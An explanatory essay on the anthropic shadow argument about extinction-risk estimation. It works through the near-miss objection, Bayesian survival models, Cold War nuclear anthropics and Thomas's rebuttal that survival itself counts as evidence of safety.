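# The near-miss objection to the anthropic shadow argument

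## What does the anthropic shadow argument claim?

The anthropic shadow argument concerns how people estimate the risk of human extinction. Scientists usually judge the frequency of a rare disaster from its traces, for example by counting craters or dating layers of volcanic ash. This method can't detect past disasters that would have left nobody alive, because nobody would be here to find the traces. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that for this reason we systematically underestimate how often nature produces the worst catastrophes. They used "anthropic shadow" to mean the part of the past that we could never find in our record because it would have prevented our existence. The term now also covers the resulting underestimate. Critics can reply with the near-miss objection, which holds that if such catastrophes were really common, the record should also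 contain many that people survived or narrowly avoided.

The idea was a few years old by 2010. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, pointed out that even if cosmic catastrophes were very frequent, we should still expect to find ourselves on a planet that had escaped them so far. The idea also came up in a dispute about life on other planets. Supporters of the "rare Earth" hypothesis, who think complex life is very uncommon, had noticed that Earth's catastrophes look suspiciously well balanced, mild enough for life to survive but violent enough to clear the way for new species. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, replied that selection effects badly skew any inference from Earth's past about how typical that past is. The 2007 paper already contains the simple model at the centre of the 2010 paper, with the same numbers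 in the example.

### Observation selection effects

Sarah fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes, and every fish she lands is longer than six inches. She shouldn't conclude that the pond has no small fish, because her catch would look the same whether it had many or none. Thomas (2024) tells this version of the story in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Bostrom (2002) opens *Anthropic Bias* with an earlier version, which he traces to the astronomer Arthur Eddington.

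This works only if Sarah knows about the holes. If she had no idea how big they were, a catch of only big fish would give her some reason to think that there were no small ones. If she also knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in this particular pond, then the big holes are themselves good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she still could not have caught one. Thomas adds this detail to argue that the plain fishing story may be a bad guide to extinction risk.

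An observation selection effect is a distortion of the same kind, except that the filter is the need for an observer. Bostrom gives the example of intelligent life on Earth. However rare such life is among Earth-like planets, anyone who wonders about it must come from a planet where it evolved, so its evolution here is little evidence of whether it is common. This reasoning requires a universe big enough that intelligent life would have arisen somewhere whether it is common or rare. If a hypothesis made such life so improbable that it would most likely have arisen nowhere, our existence would count against that hypothesis.

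Philosophers have two standard principles for handling evidence like this, usually defined as Bostrom defined them. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were randomly drawn from a set of observers called your reference class. Rocks are clearly not in this class, but chimpanzees and Neanderthals are borderline cases. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you treat your own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

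In a thought experiment of Bostrom's, SSA alone gives different probabilities from SSA combined with SIA. A machine tosses a fair coin. On tails it creates one man, with a black beard, in a dark room. On heads it creates two men in separate dark rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. You are one of these men. While the room is dark, your probability for heads is 1/2 under SSA alone. If you add SIA, it is 2/3, because heads creates twice as many people. Then the lights come on and you see that your beard is black. Under SSA alone, your probability for heads falls to 1/3, because only half of the men created on heads have black beards. With both principles, it falls to 1/2.

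The disagreement arises because the coin determines how many people exist. An extinction-level catastrophe does too, so the choice of principle could affect what we should infer from having survived. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, note that different choices of reference class can also lead to substantially different conclusions about life elsewhere, although they argue that the problem goes away if the class is large enough for the question. Ćirković and colleagues treat "we exist" as ordinary evidence in their calculation and do not build their model on either principle.

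### A single catastrophe

The simplest version of the model has one possible catastrophe in one period of the past, such as an enormous volcanic eruption in the last million years. Let P be the probability that it happened, before we take our existence into account, and let Q be the probability that humanity survives if it does. Both are fixed numbers. In the model, we are certain to exist if there was no eruption, and we exist with probability Q if there was one.

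Bayes's rule then gives the probability that the eruption happened, given that we are here. There are two ways for us to exist. Either there was no eruption, with probability 1 − P, or there was one and humanity survived it, with probability PQ. The answer is the second probability divided by the sum of both:

P(catastrophe | we exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Unless Q is 1, or P is 0 or 1, this is always smaller than P. Observers find fewer catastrophes behind them than the true chance would suggest, because many of the worlds that had one have no observers left. Ćirković and colleagues measure the gap with an "overconfidence parameter", η, which is the true probability divided by the probability given our existence:

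η = P ÷ [PQ / (1 − P + PQ)] = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

Their example has P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1. Out of a thousand planets like ours, 500 have no eruption, and all of those still have people. The other 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high, so η is 5.5.

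Ćirković and colleagues read the 5.5 as the factor by which the actual probability exceeds our initial estimate. That makes sense for somebody who surveys the inhabited planets, sees eruptions on 1 in 11 of them, and takes this to be the rate at which eruptions happen. But the calculation started from a known P, whereas a geologist starts from the record and has to work back to P. Thomas denies that the factor applies to the geologist's problem.

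The size of the factor depends mostly on Q. These are the values of η for a few combinations, with the largest value possible for each Q in the last column:

| Chance of survival (Q) | P = 0.5 | P = 0.1 | P = 0.01 | Upper limit (1/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.99 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 9.1 | 9.91 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 50.5 | 90.1 | 99.01 | 100 |

The numerator can be rewritten as 1 − P(1 − Q), which is never more than 1, so η never exceeds 1/Q. It gets closest to 1/Q when the catastrophe is rare. For nine out of ten catastrophes to be hidden, that kind of catastrophe must kill everyone about nine times out of ten. The shadow is very small for events that humanity usually survives.

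As Q goes to 0, η grows without limit for any P below 1. When Q is exactly 0, the probability of finding the catastrophe in our past is zero whatever P was, so we would see a clean record whether the world was safe or very dangerous. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for events certain to wipe us out, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They apply this conclusion to some well-known arguments for the safety of particle colliders.

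### Severity and time

Real catastrophes vary in severity, and some happened a very long time ago, so Ćirković and colleagues draw a diagram with time on one axis, from the formation of the Earth to the present, and severity on the other. A sloping line, which they call the "anthropic compatibility boundary", separates events that are compatible with our being here now, which lie below it, from those in the shadow above it.

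The line slopes because life needs time to recover. The impact that probably killed off the dinosaurs 65 million years ago did not stop humans from appearing much later, but it likely made the planet unfit for observers to evolve for some time afterwards. An equally devastating impact in the recent past would have left no time for anyone like us to evolve. So the more recent an event is, the milder it must have been for us to be here to find it. The actual shape of the boundary is unknown, and the authors say it need not be a straight line.

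As a possible illustration, "Anthropic Shadow" plots the sizes of known impact craters against their ages, using the 2010 edition of the Earth Impact Database. The region for large, recent craters is empty, and the only clear outlier is the Chicxulub crater from the end of the dinosaurs. The paper also argues that we could never find traces of a 100-kilometre object that hit Earth in the last million years, or at any time since animals and plants became abundant about 545 million years ago, because we would not exist if one had. The absence of such a crater therefore doesn't by itself show that these impacts have a negligible probability.

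I don't think that last point is in dispute, but the plot is weak evidence for a shadow. Large impacts are rarer than small ones, so the plot would probably show none in a short stretch of recent time even if no observer's existence depended on their absence. Many of the crater ages are also poorly known, as the authors acknowledge, and erosion removes old craters for reasons unrelated to observers.

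### Which hazards are affected

Ćirković and colleagues give three conditions for the bias to affect estimates of a hazard. The hazard could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, its probability is sufficiently uncertain, and estimates of its frequency rest largely on Earth's own record. The hazards they list are asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, nearby supernovae and gamma-ray bursts (violent explosions of stars), and extremely strong solar flares.

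The third condition offers a way to avoid the shadow. Astronomers can estimate the chance that a passing black hole destroys the Earth from what they know about which objects populate our part of the galaxy. That knowledge doesn't depend on Earth having survived, so the shadow hardly affects the estimate. Earth's history alone would be useless for this, however complete. Supernovae are a mixed case, because astronomers can count them in other galaxies. Even for impacts, telescope searches for nearby asteroids and comets had become more important than crater counts by 2010.

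The paper is mainly about natural hazards. It mentions nuclear war, biological accidents and artificial intelligence as possible causes of extinction, but it says that it is generally difficult to learn about man-made hazards from statistics of deep history. It makes an exception for physics accidents, since a process that an accelerator might set off could conceivably also occur in nature.

### What survivors can still learn

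Two passages in the paper anticipate the near-miss objection. One of them comes from a second model, with several possible disasters instead of one. There are N occasions on which a disaster could strike. On each occasion it strikes with probability α, and each disaster kills everyone with probability β, so that 1 − β plays the part of Q. The probability that observers exist and have exactly k disasters behind them is

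P(k disasters, observers exist | α, β) = C(N, k) × α^k × (1 − α)^(N−k) × (1 − β)^k

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k occasions had the disasters. The last factor, (1 − β)^k, is the chance of getting through all k of them. With k = 0 it equals 1, and a record with no disasters in it carries no information about how deadly they are. As k rises, high values of β quickly become implausible. Ćirković and colleagues say as much: once disasters are common in the record, they cannot be extremely severe.

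This effect can be large. The paper starts with all values of α and β equally likely, so the probability that β is above 0.9, the lethality in the volcano example, is 10% if the record contains no disasters. One survived disaster lowers it to 1%, and two lower it to 0.1%. (The paper prints the normalising factor in the relevant equation upside down, but these figures use the correct one.) The inference only works if every disaster in the class is equally deadly. Two small eruptions that everyone was bound to survive are very little evidence of how deadly a giant one would be.

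The paper does not mention that the part of the formula containing α is the same as for a series of coin tosses. Because α and β start out independent here, the estimate of α peaks at k/N, the frequency that survivors observe, however lethal the disasters are. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that survivors who trust their record will underestimate the danger.

In the other passage, Ćirković and colleagues say that one could in principle reduce the bias in the crater record by starting with impacts too small to have threatened our existence and extrapolating to the large ones. One could then compare the result with the sizes of craters on other bodies in the solar system, without having to date those craters. The Moon's surface erodes far more slowly than Earth's, but using the lunar record directly would require precise dates for a large set of craters, which they considered beyond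 existing techniques. Most of the big lunar craters also come from an unusually violent period about 4 billion years ago.

They were not optimistic about the extrapolation either. Nobody knows how large an impact would have had to be to stop observers from evolving, so it is unclear where the extrapolation should start. The sizes of craters on other bodies also give only an average over time, which could be a poor guide to the danger in any particular period if the rate of impacts has varied a lot.

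## Why should a high hidden rate leave near misses behind?

A catastrophe that kills everyone nine times out of ten leaves survivors the tenth time. If catastrophes like this were common, most worlds would be dead, but people on the surviving worlds should often find one in their past. A long record with none in it is therefore a reason to doubt that the hidden rate is high. Someone who makes this objection can agree that the fatal catastrophes are missing from our record, but finds it hard to believe that the survivable ones are missing too.

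The objection comes from blog posts and forum comments, many about the Cold War, and doesn't seem to have a canonical paper. People sometimes argue that the Cold War can't tell us whether nuclear deterrence works, because if it had failed we wouldn't be here to discuss it. Kaufman (2013), in *Anthropic Arguments and MAD*, replied that this argument only works if a nuclear war would have killed everyone. Kaufman expected a war to kill billions but leave many survivors, while admitting to not having read the research thoroughly. Some of the survivors' descendants would now be looking back on a war, so the fact that we aren't is some evidence that deterrence works.

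*Anthropics doesn't explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* (2014) adds that anyone who explains the absence of a third world war this way also has to explain why the first two happened. I don't think this is much of a problem for the anthropic shadow argument. Those wars killed a few per cent of the world's population, so nearly as many people lived after them as would have otherwise, and a selection effect would hardly have hidden them.

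A reader's comment in the forum thread *Nuclear war anthropics* comes closer to the full objection. The thread quotes a 2021 podcast whose host, Julia Galef, says she would have put the chance of war at about 25% in many individual Cold War crises. Ten independent crises like that would leave only a 6% chance of peace, so either we were lucky or the estimates are too high. The reader pointed out that such crises could also have ended in a war that left survivors. The more crises there were, the more such histories there should be, and with enough crises we would be more likely to find ourselves in one of them than in a world at peace. But the reader also noted that a peaceful world holds far more people than any one post-war world.

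Michael Vassar has similarly argued that if nuclear wars were common, we should expect to find past nuclear mass deaths in the fossil record, because such wars probably wouldn't kill everyone and the survivors would rebuild. For natural hazards, a commenter on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* calls the anthropic shadow a weak argument because, as far as scientists can tell, humanity has rarely or never come close to extinction.

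These arguments use partial catastrophes and near misses as evidence. A partial catastrophe happens but leaves observers alive, as when an eruption kills half of humanity. In a near miss, such as a false alarm that almost starts a war, the catastrophe never happens. How survivable the hazard is affects how many partial catastrophes we should expect, but not how many near misses.

### A limit on the hidden rate

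Suppose that catastrophes strike at random, λ times per million years on average, and that humanity survives each one with probability Q, as in the volcano example. Suppose also that our own survival tells us nothing about λ. Jonas Moss defended this second assumption in the comments on *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022). Moss argued that, since nobody can observe a world without observers, we should consider only the worlds where humanity survived and ask how probable our record is among them. Moss later gave up the argument, but the assumption is useful here because it does not weaken the shadow.

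Now sort the catastrophes into those that kill everyone, which arrive at a rate of λ(1 − Q), and those that people survive, which arrive at a rate of λQ. Because they strike at random, the number of fatal ones in a period has no effect on the number of survivable ones. The worlds that still have observers are the ones with no fatal catastrophes, and this condition doesn't change how many survivable ones they had. In a record of length T, people should therefore expect to find

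λ × Q × T partial catastrophes

and the chance that they find none is e^(−λQT). This falls to 5% when λQT is about 3. So if the record contains no partial catastrophes, we can say with 95% confidence that

λ ≤ 3 / (QT)

At any rate above the 95% limit, fewer than one in twenty surviving worlds would have a record as clean as ours. For a million years without a partial catastrophe, the limit is 6 catastrophes per million years if Q is 0.5, 30 if Q is 0.1, and 3,000 if Q is 0.001. One partial catastrophe in the record would raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7.

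If everyone always survived, the limit would be 3 per million years. The shadow raises this by a factor of 1/Q, which is also the largest possible overconfidence factor. So the near-miss objection doesn't remove the shadow. But someone who thinks people survive one catastrophe in ten can't also claim that thousands occurred during a million years with a clean record.

The limit makes a very large allowance for the anthropic shadow because it ignores how unlikely survival would be at a high rate. At 30 catastrophes per million years with Q = 0.1, about 27 would be fatal, and only one world in 500 billion would survive the million years. Counting this as evidence against such a high rate gives a much lower limit.

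The formula also assumes a constant rate, which isn't quite right for impacts. A reader commenting under *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster* points out that a body that has already hit something is no longer a threat, and that the number of large ones on orbits that cross Earth's is limited. A limit from one era may therefore be wrong for another.

### Hazards that nobody survives

As Q approaches 0, the upper limit on the rate grows without bound. Vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached, is an example of a catastrophe with a Q of 0. It has no mild version that anyone could survive, so we can't use the absence of partial catastrophes to limit its rate. Thomas thinks a clean record is evidence of a low rate even when Q is 0, but that argument relies on counting survival as evidence.

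The same problem can arise in less exotic cases. The formula works if the one catastrophe in ten that people survive comes from the same source as the nine that kill them. If the deadly catastrophes have a different source, their Q is 0, however many milder ones people have survived.

Near misses can help us estimate the hidden rate because nobody dies in them. Suppose each dangerous occasion becomes a catastrophe with probability c. Then there are (1 − c)/c near misses for every catastrophe, or 99 to 1 if c is 1%. At that ratio, a million years without a near miss would limit the catastrophe rate to about 0.03 per million years, even if every catastrophe kills everyone.

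The value of c is hard to know. Galef's 25% implies three near misses for every war. In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) uses a ratio of 50 to 100 near misses per accident, taken from known technical systems, and infers from the nuclear record that the anthropic shadow for nuclear war is probably small. He reasons that if a hazard produces 100 near misses per catastrophe and we know of far fewer than 100, we have no reason to think that a catastrophe is missing. With Galef's ratio, the same record would look very lucky. The philosopher Toby Ord, in conversation with Galef, said that it is very easy to go wrong when assigning probabilities like these after the fact.

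Small events also provide evidence about how often large ones happen, as Ćirković and colleagues noted for craters. Suppose a planet's record contains 1,000 impacts above a certain size, 100 above ten times that size, and 10 above a hundred times that size. If the pattern continues, about one impact should have exceeded a thousand times that size, whether or not anyone could have survived it.

This extrapolation assumes a smooth tail, meaning that the same process produces small and large events and that the pattern doesn't suddenly change beyond the sizes we can observe. A separate source of giant impacts would make the extrapolated rate too low, and a physical limit on impact size would make it too high.

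Turchin treats a missing tail as possible evidence of a shadow. As with the empty region of the crater plot, the strength of that evidence depends on how many large events we should have expected. If we expected ten giant impacts based on the smaller craters and found none, a shadow would be one explanation, but finding none would be unsurprising if we expected only a hundredth of an impact.

The commenter who pointed out the scarcity of near-extinctions also tried to defend the anthropic shadow, suggesting that observers like us with a far higher background risk might have seen much the same history as our ancestors did. That would be true if Q were close to 0 and the hazard produced no near misses or smaller events, but not if people often survived the hazard. The commenter later worried that this argument was "too clever".

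### When a catastrophe leaves fewer observers

We have so far treated worlds as either having observers or having none, but a nuclear war could leave a world with fewer observers. Kaufman suggested that we oversample peaceful outcomes roughly by the ratio of today's population to the population there would have been after a war. The closer this ratio is to one, the more we can learn from our peaceful record.

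Suppose there are 1,000 worlds like ours, each with 100 observers today if it stayed at peace and 30 if it had a war, and that we are equally likely to be any of these observers. If war was 90% likely, the 100 peaceful worlds hold 10,000 observers and the 900 post-war worlds hold 27,000, so our probability of having a peaceful past is 10,000/37,000, or 0.27. If war was only 10% likely, the 900 peaceful worlds hold 90,000 observers and the 100 post-war worlds hold 3,000, so the probability is 0.97. A peaceful past therefore favours the 10% hypothesis over the 90% hypothesis by 0.97 to 0.27, or about 3.6 to 1.

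In general, if war has probability X and leaves a fraction r of the observers, the probability of a peaceful past is (1 − X) / (1 − X + rX). The result depends heavily on r:

| Observers left after a war (r) | Chance of a peaceful past if war was 90% likely | If war was 10% likely | Evidence for the safer hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 5% | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.99 | 1.9 to 1 |
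| 30% | 0.27 | 0.97 | 3.6 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.95 | 5.2 to 1 |
| All | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9 to 1 |

The shadow is total only in the top row. In the bottom row, peace has its ordinary weight as evidence.

*Nuclear Fine-Tuning* (2022), a forum post by an undergraduate philosophy student, uses an equivalent formula to defend the shadow. It assumes that a war would reduce the population by 95%, and concludes that the historical record will always make deterrence look effective, whether it is or not. The post's own numbers don't support this. If 95% of worlds had a war, 49% of the people alive today would have one in their past, compared with almost nobody if only 5% of worlds had one. Our peaceful record would therefore still be weak evidence for the safer hypothesis, favouring it by about two to one.

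Defenders of the shadow can also argue that r should count only some people. One commenter under the post suggested that a war could halve the population but cut the number of scientists by a factor of ten, because it would destroy the cities with universities. If we count only people who can think about anthropic reasoning, r is 10% instead of 50%, and the evidence drops from 5.2:1 to 1.9:1. The post's author replied that any type of observer can be relevant and that the choice is subjective.

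Shrinking the class of observers too far would make our existence "explain" every fact we know. "Anthropics doesn't explain why the Cold War stayed Cold" uses the example of King George VI, who had five siblings. Nobody could know this in a world where he had six, so if we counted only people who share all of our knowledge, a sixth sibling would remove observers just as surely as a nuclear war. Anyone who narrows the class to protect the shadow needs a reason to stop before this point.

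### Could the evidence be missing too?

The limit assumes that people find every partial catastrophe. If they find only a fraction d, the limit rises to 3/(dQT). A disaster that kills most of humanity might also destroy the written records of it, but would be less likely to remove a crater or a layer of ash. If Q = 0.1 and half of partial catastrophes go undetected, the limit for a million years in which none are found rises from 30 to 60.

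A 2026 simulation of 100,000 worlds measured the bias that arises because fewer people live after a disaster, even if those people know their history perfectly. Each world started with ten people and grew towards a maximum population, while disasters killed between 2% and 100% of its inhabitants. The average observer underestimated the chance of survivable disasters only slightly, because populations usually recovered. In a second version, the worst disasters also did lasting damage to the growth rate and the maximum population. The average observer then put the chance of the most severe survivable disasters at about half its true value.

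The results were sensitive to the settings, and the simulation's author suspects that the real effect is much stronger, mainly because there is no sign of aliens and human history contains many apparent close calls. The model includes neither of these facts. A factor of two isn't enough to hide a very high rate, unless Q is already tiny.

The near-miss objection is harder to apply to hazards that build up over time, because they may not produce near misses. A balloon doesn't partly burst a few times before it bursts completely. Turchin uses the term "anthropic fragility" for a situation in which a very probable catastrophe has failed to happen only by luck. Something accumulates slowly, like the pressure in the balloon, and the catastrophe becomes inevitable or much more likely once it passes a threshold. Human actions are pushing it towards that threshold, and nobody knows where the threshold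 is. People might add more air, or they might do something that never happened in nature, like poking the balloon with a pin.

Turchin's main example is runaway global warming. Earth has been about 15°C warmer than today without tipping into a "moist greenhouse", a stable climate about 45°C hotter than the present one. A naive reading would put the threshold between these two figures. Turchin divides both by ten, so the threshold could lie between 1.5°C and 4.5°C of warming. Turchin gets the factor of ten from a rough calculation of how long a system can be expected to last once a catastrophe is overdue, and from assuming that fragility increases in proportion, but no climate physics supports applying it to temperatures.

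The formula 3/(QT) fails for a hazard like this, because catastrophes don't arrive at a constant rate and there may be no partial ones. But a hazard that builds up can still give warnings. Turchin's list of possible signs of a shadow includes smaller catastrophes that might precede a larger one, and he counts a sharp warming 55 million years ago as a near miss for the climate.

A strong shadow also requires enormous luck. In one of Turchin's toy examples, a sterilising explosion has a half-life of 100 million years, so a planet has about 1 chance in 35 trillion of lasting 4.5 billion years. With a half-life of 10 million years, the chance is about 1 in 10^135. A reader of *A Pin and a Balloon* objected that a strong shadow would make our existence far less likely than the apparent absence of other civilisations suggests. The reply was that fragility needs a shadow of only a few orders of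 magnitude. A shadow of that size is easier to accept, but it also implies a less extreme danger.

Some disasters might be fatal only in combination. Armstrong (2014), in *Anthropic signature*, imagined that civilisation would collapse only if a large pandemic and a large recession happened at the same time. Survivors would find many large pandemics and large recessions in their past, but never both at once. Small pandemics and recessions would look uncorrelated, while large ones would look negatively correlated. Armstrong proposed looking for this change in correlation as a sign of catastrophes that we escaped.

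Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote "Anthropic Shadow", worked out the simplest case in the comments. Two independent disasters each have a 50% chance of happening, and everyone dies only if both happen. Survivors see one of three equally likely outcomes: neither disaster, only the first, or only the second. Among survivors, the correlation between the disasters is therefore −0.5, although neither influences the other.

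The effect almost disappears when the disasters are rare. If each has about a 1% chance per year, Sandberg's formula gives a correlation of about −0.01. Independent disasters should then coincide once in 10,000 years, so people would need about 30,000 years of records without a coincidence to find that suspicious at the 95% level. Another commenter noticed the same difficulty, and added that if the disasters were common enough to show a clear anti-correlation, the fatal combination could happen soon.

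Survivors could still estimate how often such a combination should occur by counting each kind of disaster separately and multiplying the two rates. With a true rate of 1% per year for each, their estimate would be only about 2% too low. Even in Sandberg's extreme case, they would estimate 1 in 9 instead of the true 1 in 4. But they would have to know that the two disasters are independent and suspect that the combination is deadly, which their own history could not have shown them.

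## Is our survival itself evidence of safety?

The limit 3/(QT) assumes the main premise of the anthropic shadow argument, that our own survival is no evidence of how often catastrophes happen. Thomas disagrees, arguing that our survival is ordinary evidence for a low catastrophe rate and that once we count it, there is no shadow left to correct for.

In *Anthropics made easy?*, Armstrong asks whether the fact that we survived the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous. It is. We were more likely to survive a safe Cold War than a dangerous one, so by Bayes's rule our survival makes a safe one more probable. Five of the seven people Armstrong asked in person got this wrong, and Armstrong had worked it out only a few months earlier. People go wrong by reasoning that if we are having this conversation, humanity survived, however dangerous the Cold War was. This is true, but it doesn't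 answer how likely it is that the Cold War was safe, given that we survived.

### Two effects that cancel

Suppose Q is 0.1 and geologists find two catastrophes in the last million years, both of which people survived. If we ignore our own survival, the best estimate of the catastrophe rate is 20 per million years, because people survive one in ten catastrophes and geologists found two. A believer in the anthropic shadow would give this estimate.

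But at that rate we should expect 18 fatal catastrophes in a million years, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 66 million. If the true rate is 2, we should expect 1.8 fatal ones, and the chance of having none is 17%. The table multiplies the chance of surviving the million years by the chance that the survivors find exactly two catastrophes behind them:

| Catastrophes per million years (λ) | Chance of survival | Chance that survivors find exactly two | Both together |
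|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.45% | 0.18% |
| 2 | 17% | 1.6% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 7.6% | 0.084% |
| 10 | 0.012% | 18% | 0.0023% |
| 20 | 0.0000015% | 27% | 0.0000004% |

The third column is highest at a rate of 20, where it is about 17 times its value at a rate of 2. Survival is about 11 million times as likely at a rate of 2 as at a rate of 20. The last column takes both into account and is highest at 2, the number of catastrophes the geologists found.

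This isn't a coincidence of the numbers. The last column is the chance that exactly two catastrophes happen, multiplied by Q², the chance that people survive both:

(λ² × e^(−λ) / 2) × Q²

Q² is 1 in 100 whatever the rate is, so it isn't evidence for one rate over another. Likewise, in the second model of Ćirković and colleagues, the estimate peaked at the observed frequency however lethal the disasters were.

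If the record contains no catastrophes, its probability is e^(−λT), and the 95% limit is 3 per million years whatever Q is. This holds even if Q is 0, where Ćirković and colleagues said that we should have no confidence in the historical record. When we ignored survival, the limit was 30 for a Q of 0.1 and 3,000 for a Q of 0.001. Thomas compares this case to a coin that lands tails 1,000 times in a row, from which we should conclude that its chance of heads is close to zero. An estimate of exactly zero is probably too low, but for reasons unrelated to anthropics.

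### What the 5.5 means

Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 in the volcano example, which is the right factor for predicting how often survivors will see eruptions. If you already know that each generation has a 1/2 chance of an eruption, and that none of the eruptions was fatal, you should expect to find eruptions in about 1 generation out of 11.

The geologist knows only the frequency, f. Given that nobody died out, the chance that best fits it is

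f / (Q + (1 − Q) × f)

which turns 1/11 back into 1/2. It would be a mistake to stop there. A world with an even chance of an eruption in every generation would get through 22 generations only about once in 500,000 tries, while a world with a chance of 1/11 would do so 15% of the time. When the geologist counts this too, the best estimate goes back to 1/11.

Thomas calls the mistake a form of base-rate neglect. A negative test is strong evidence that a patient doesn't have a disease, but a doctor who was almost certain of the disease beforehand may still think it likely. Similarly, finding eruptions in 1 generation out of 11 raises the estimate a lot, but survival had already lowered it to near zero.

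### Jack, Jill and the blue sky

The calculation assumes that we could have found "we survived" to be false, but defenders of the anthropic shadow can object that this was impossible. To answer them, Thomas starts with an ordinary coin and changes the case in small steps until it matches our situation.

Jacob tosses a coin many times to estimate its bias. Each time his dog, Gemma, sees heads, there is a known chance that she barks, but she never does. Her silence is more likely if there are few heads, but Jacob has already counted the heads, so he learns nothing more about the coin from her silence.

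In the analogous case, supervolcanic eruptions replace heads and extinction replaces barking. Jill is a Martian, and Martians face no risk of extinction. She studies Earth and finds that eruptions came before a certain fraction of its generations, and that none was fatal. She could have found a fatal one, so her evidence has no anthropic shadow, and she uses the observed frequency as her estimate. Jack lives on Earth and finds the same record, but he would not exist if any eruption had been fatal.

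Jack and Jill can share almost everything they know, including the history of Earth and the fact that both of them exist. They then differ only in that Jack knows he is Jack and Jill knows she is Jill. Whatever the chance of an eruption, someone with only their shared knowledge could be either of them, and the natural view is that the two possibilities are equally likely. Learning which one they are therefore gives them no evidence about eruptions, so Jack should agree with Jill. This holds even though Jack was bound to find no fatal eruptions, because he had to learn that he lives on Earth. Before learning it, he might, for all he knew, have been the Martian.

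The step from Jacob to Jill is controversial because eruptions affect how many people ever live. Suppose you don't know who you are and think you are equally likely to be anyone. You are then ten times as likely to be Jacob in a world of 10 people as in a world of 100, so learning that you are Jacob favours the smaller world. If a coin toss affects the population, you can set your probability for heads equal to the coin's known chance either before or after you learn who you are, but not both. Thomas chooses after, because we normally know who we are, and admits that people will dispute this. In a forum discussion of Thomas's paper, Lukas Finnveden noted that this choice effectively means rejecting SSA.

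Toby Crisford found the same cancellation two years earlier, in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, using a case in which nobody dies. Each catastrophe has some chance of permanently turning the sky from blue to green, and after a million years the sky is still blue. People under blue skies will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate implies, so they could make the shadow argument almost word for word. They would be wrong for the same reason as in the dog case. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues more generally that this kind of selection reasoning applies to any set of things that a selection process might have filtered, not only to observers.

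### Can we treat our existence as certain?

Considering only the worlds where humanity survived, as Moss proposes, would break the analogy with the sky. It would leave only the third column of the table, and the estimate would go back to 20.

Crisford replied with a thought experiment about Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and another fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. Most people would now be fairly sure that they have the safer gun, and by Bayes's rule the probability is 99.9%. Moss at first disagreed, finding it intuitive that you learn nothing from surviving, because a dead player can't make any inference.

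So Crisford added a second round. If you have learned nothing, you shouldn't care whether you keep your gun or swap it for the other one. But players who keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, whereas players who swap fire the dangerous gun once, and only about 1 in 1,000 survive. Moss withdrew the argument, conceding that it looked incoherent to treat survival as certain when learning about a risk but uncertain when deciding whether to take it. Moss was still uncomfortable, though, with pretending that we could have observed our own non-existence.

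Treating our existence as certain also proves too much. Physicists and philosophers often take the fact that the constants of nature allow life as a reason to believe in many universes. Crisford pointed out that this fact couldn't be a reason for anything if our existence were never surprising. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) similarly argues that the selection effect explains why we don't observe a lifeless world, but not why a world with life exists.

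In the discussion of Thomas's paper, Will Howard put the worry in terms of decisions. Players draw balls from a jar, and a red ball ends the game. After some number of rounds, the survivors choose between one more draw and a fixed 10% risk of losing. Everyone who gets this far has seen only green balls and will think the jar is safe, even if it isn't. Howard first took this to mean that players should stick with their initial beliefs, but changed position after simulating the game.

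Suppose 1,000 players have jars in which 1% of the balls are red, and another 1,000 have jars with 20%. About 818 of the first group and 12 of the second survive 20 draws. Those 12 are badly wrong if they believe their jars are safe. But survivors face an average risk of only 1.3% on the next draw, so treating survival as evidence of safety is the better policy. This would change if almost all the jars were dangerous to begin with. Survival is evidence of safety, but someone with strong independent reasons to expect danger may still be right to expect it.

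Jessica Taylor applied both SSA and SIA to an example in which the Cold War had either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing extinction, with both equally likely at the outset. A billion people live before the Cold War, and another billion live after it if humanity survives. Humanity survives the dangerous version 1% of the time and the safer version 90% of the time, so after survival the probability that it was the dangerous one falls from 50% to 1 in 91, or 1.1%. SSA and SIA agree because every world with people living after the Cold War has the same total population. SIA gives the dangerous version a lower probability at the start, since extinction leaves fewer people, but reaches the same result.

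### What if there are many inhabited planets?

Taylor's example has only one inhabited world, but the anthropic shadow argument is more plausible in a large universe. One of Thomas's own examples helps to show why. David looks for ten people who have reached the age of 100 on a Mediterranean diet, and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is weak evidence about the diet, because he would probably have found ten such people even if it were quite unhealthy. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and they had all reached 100, their survival would be good evidence that the diet is healthy. With enough planets, some will survive almost any danger, and their inhabitants may be more like the 100-year-olds David searched for than like young people picked at random.

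Nobody seems to have published a full reply to Thomas along these lines in 2025 or 2026, but Crisford had already looked for a version of the anthropic shadow argument that works. The argument works if there are a very large number of planets with life and our reference class contains only observers who live at the same point in their planet's history as we do.

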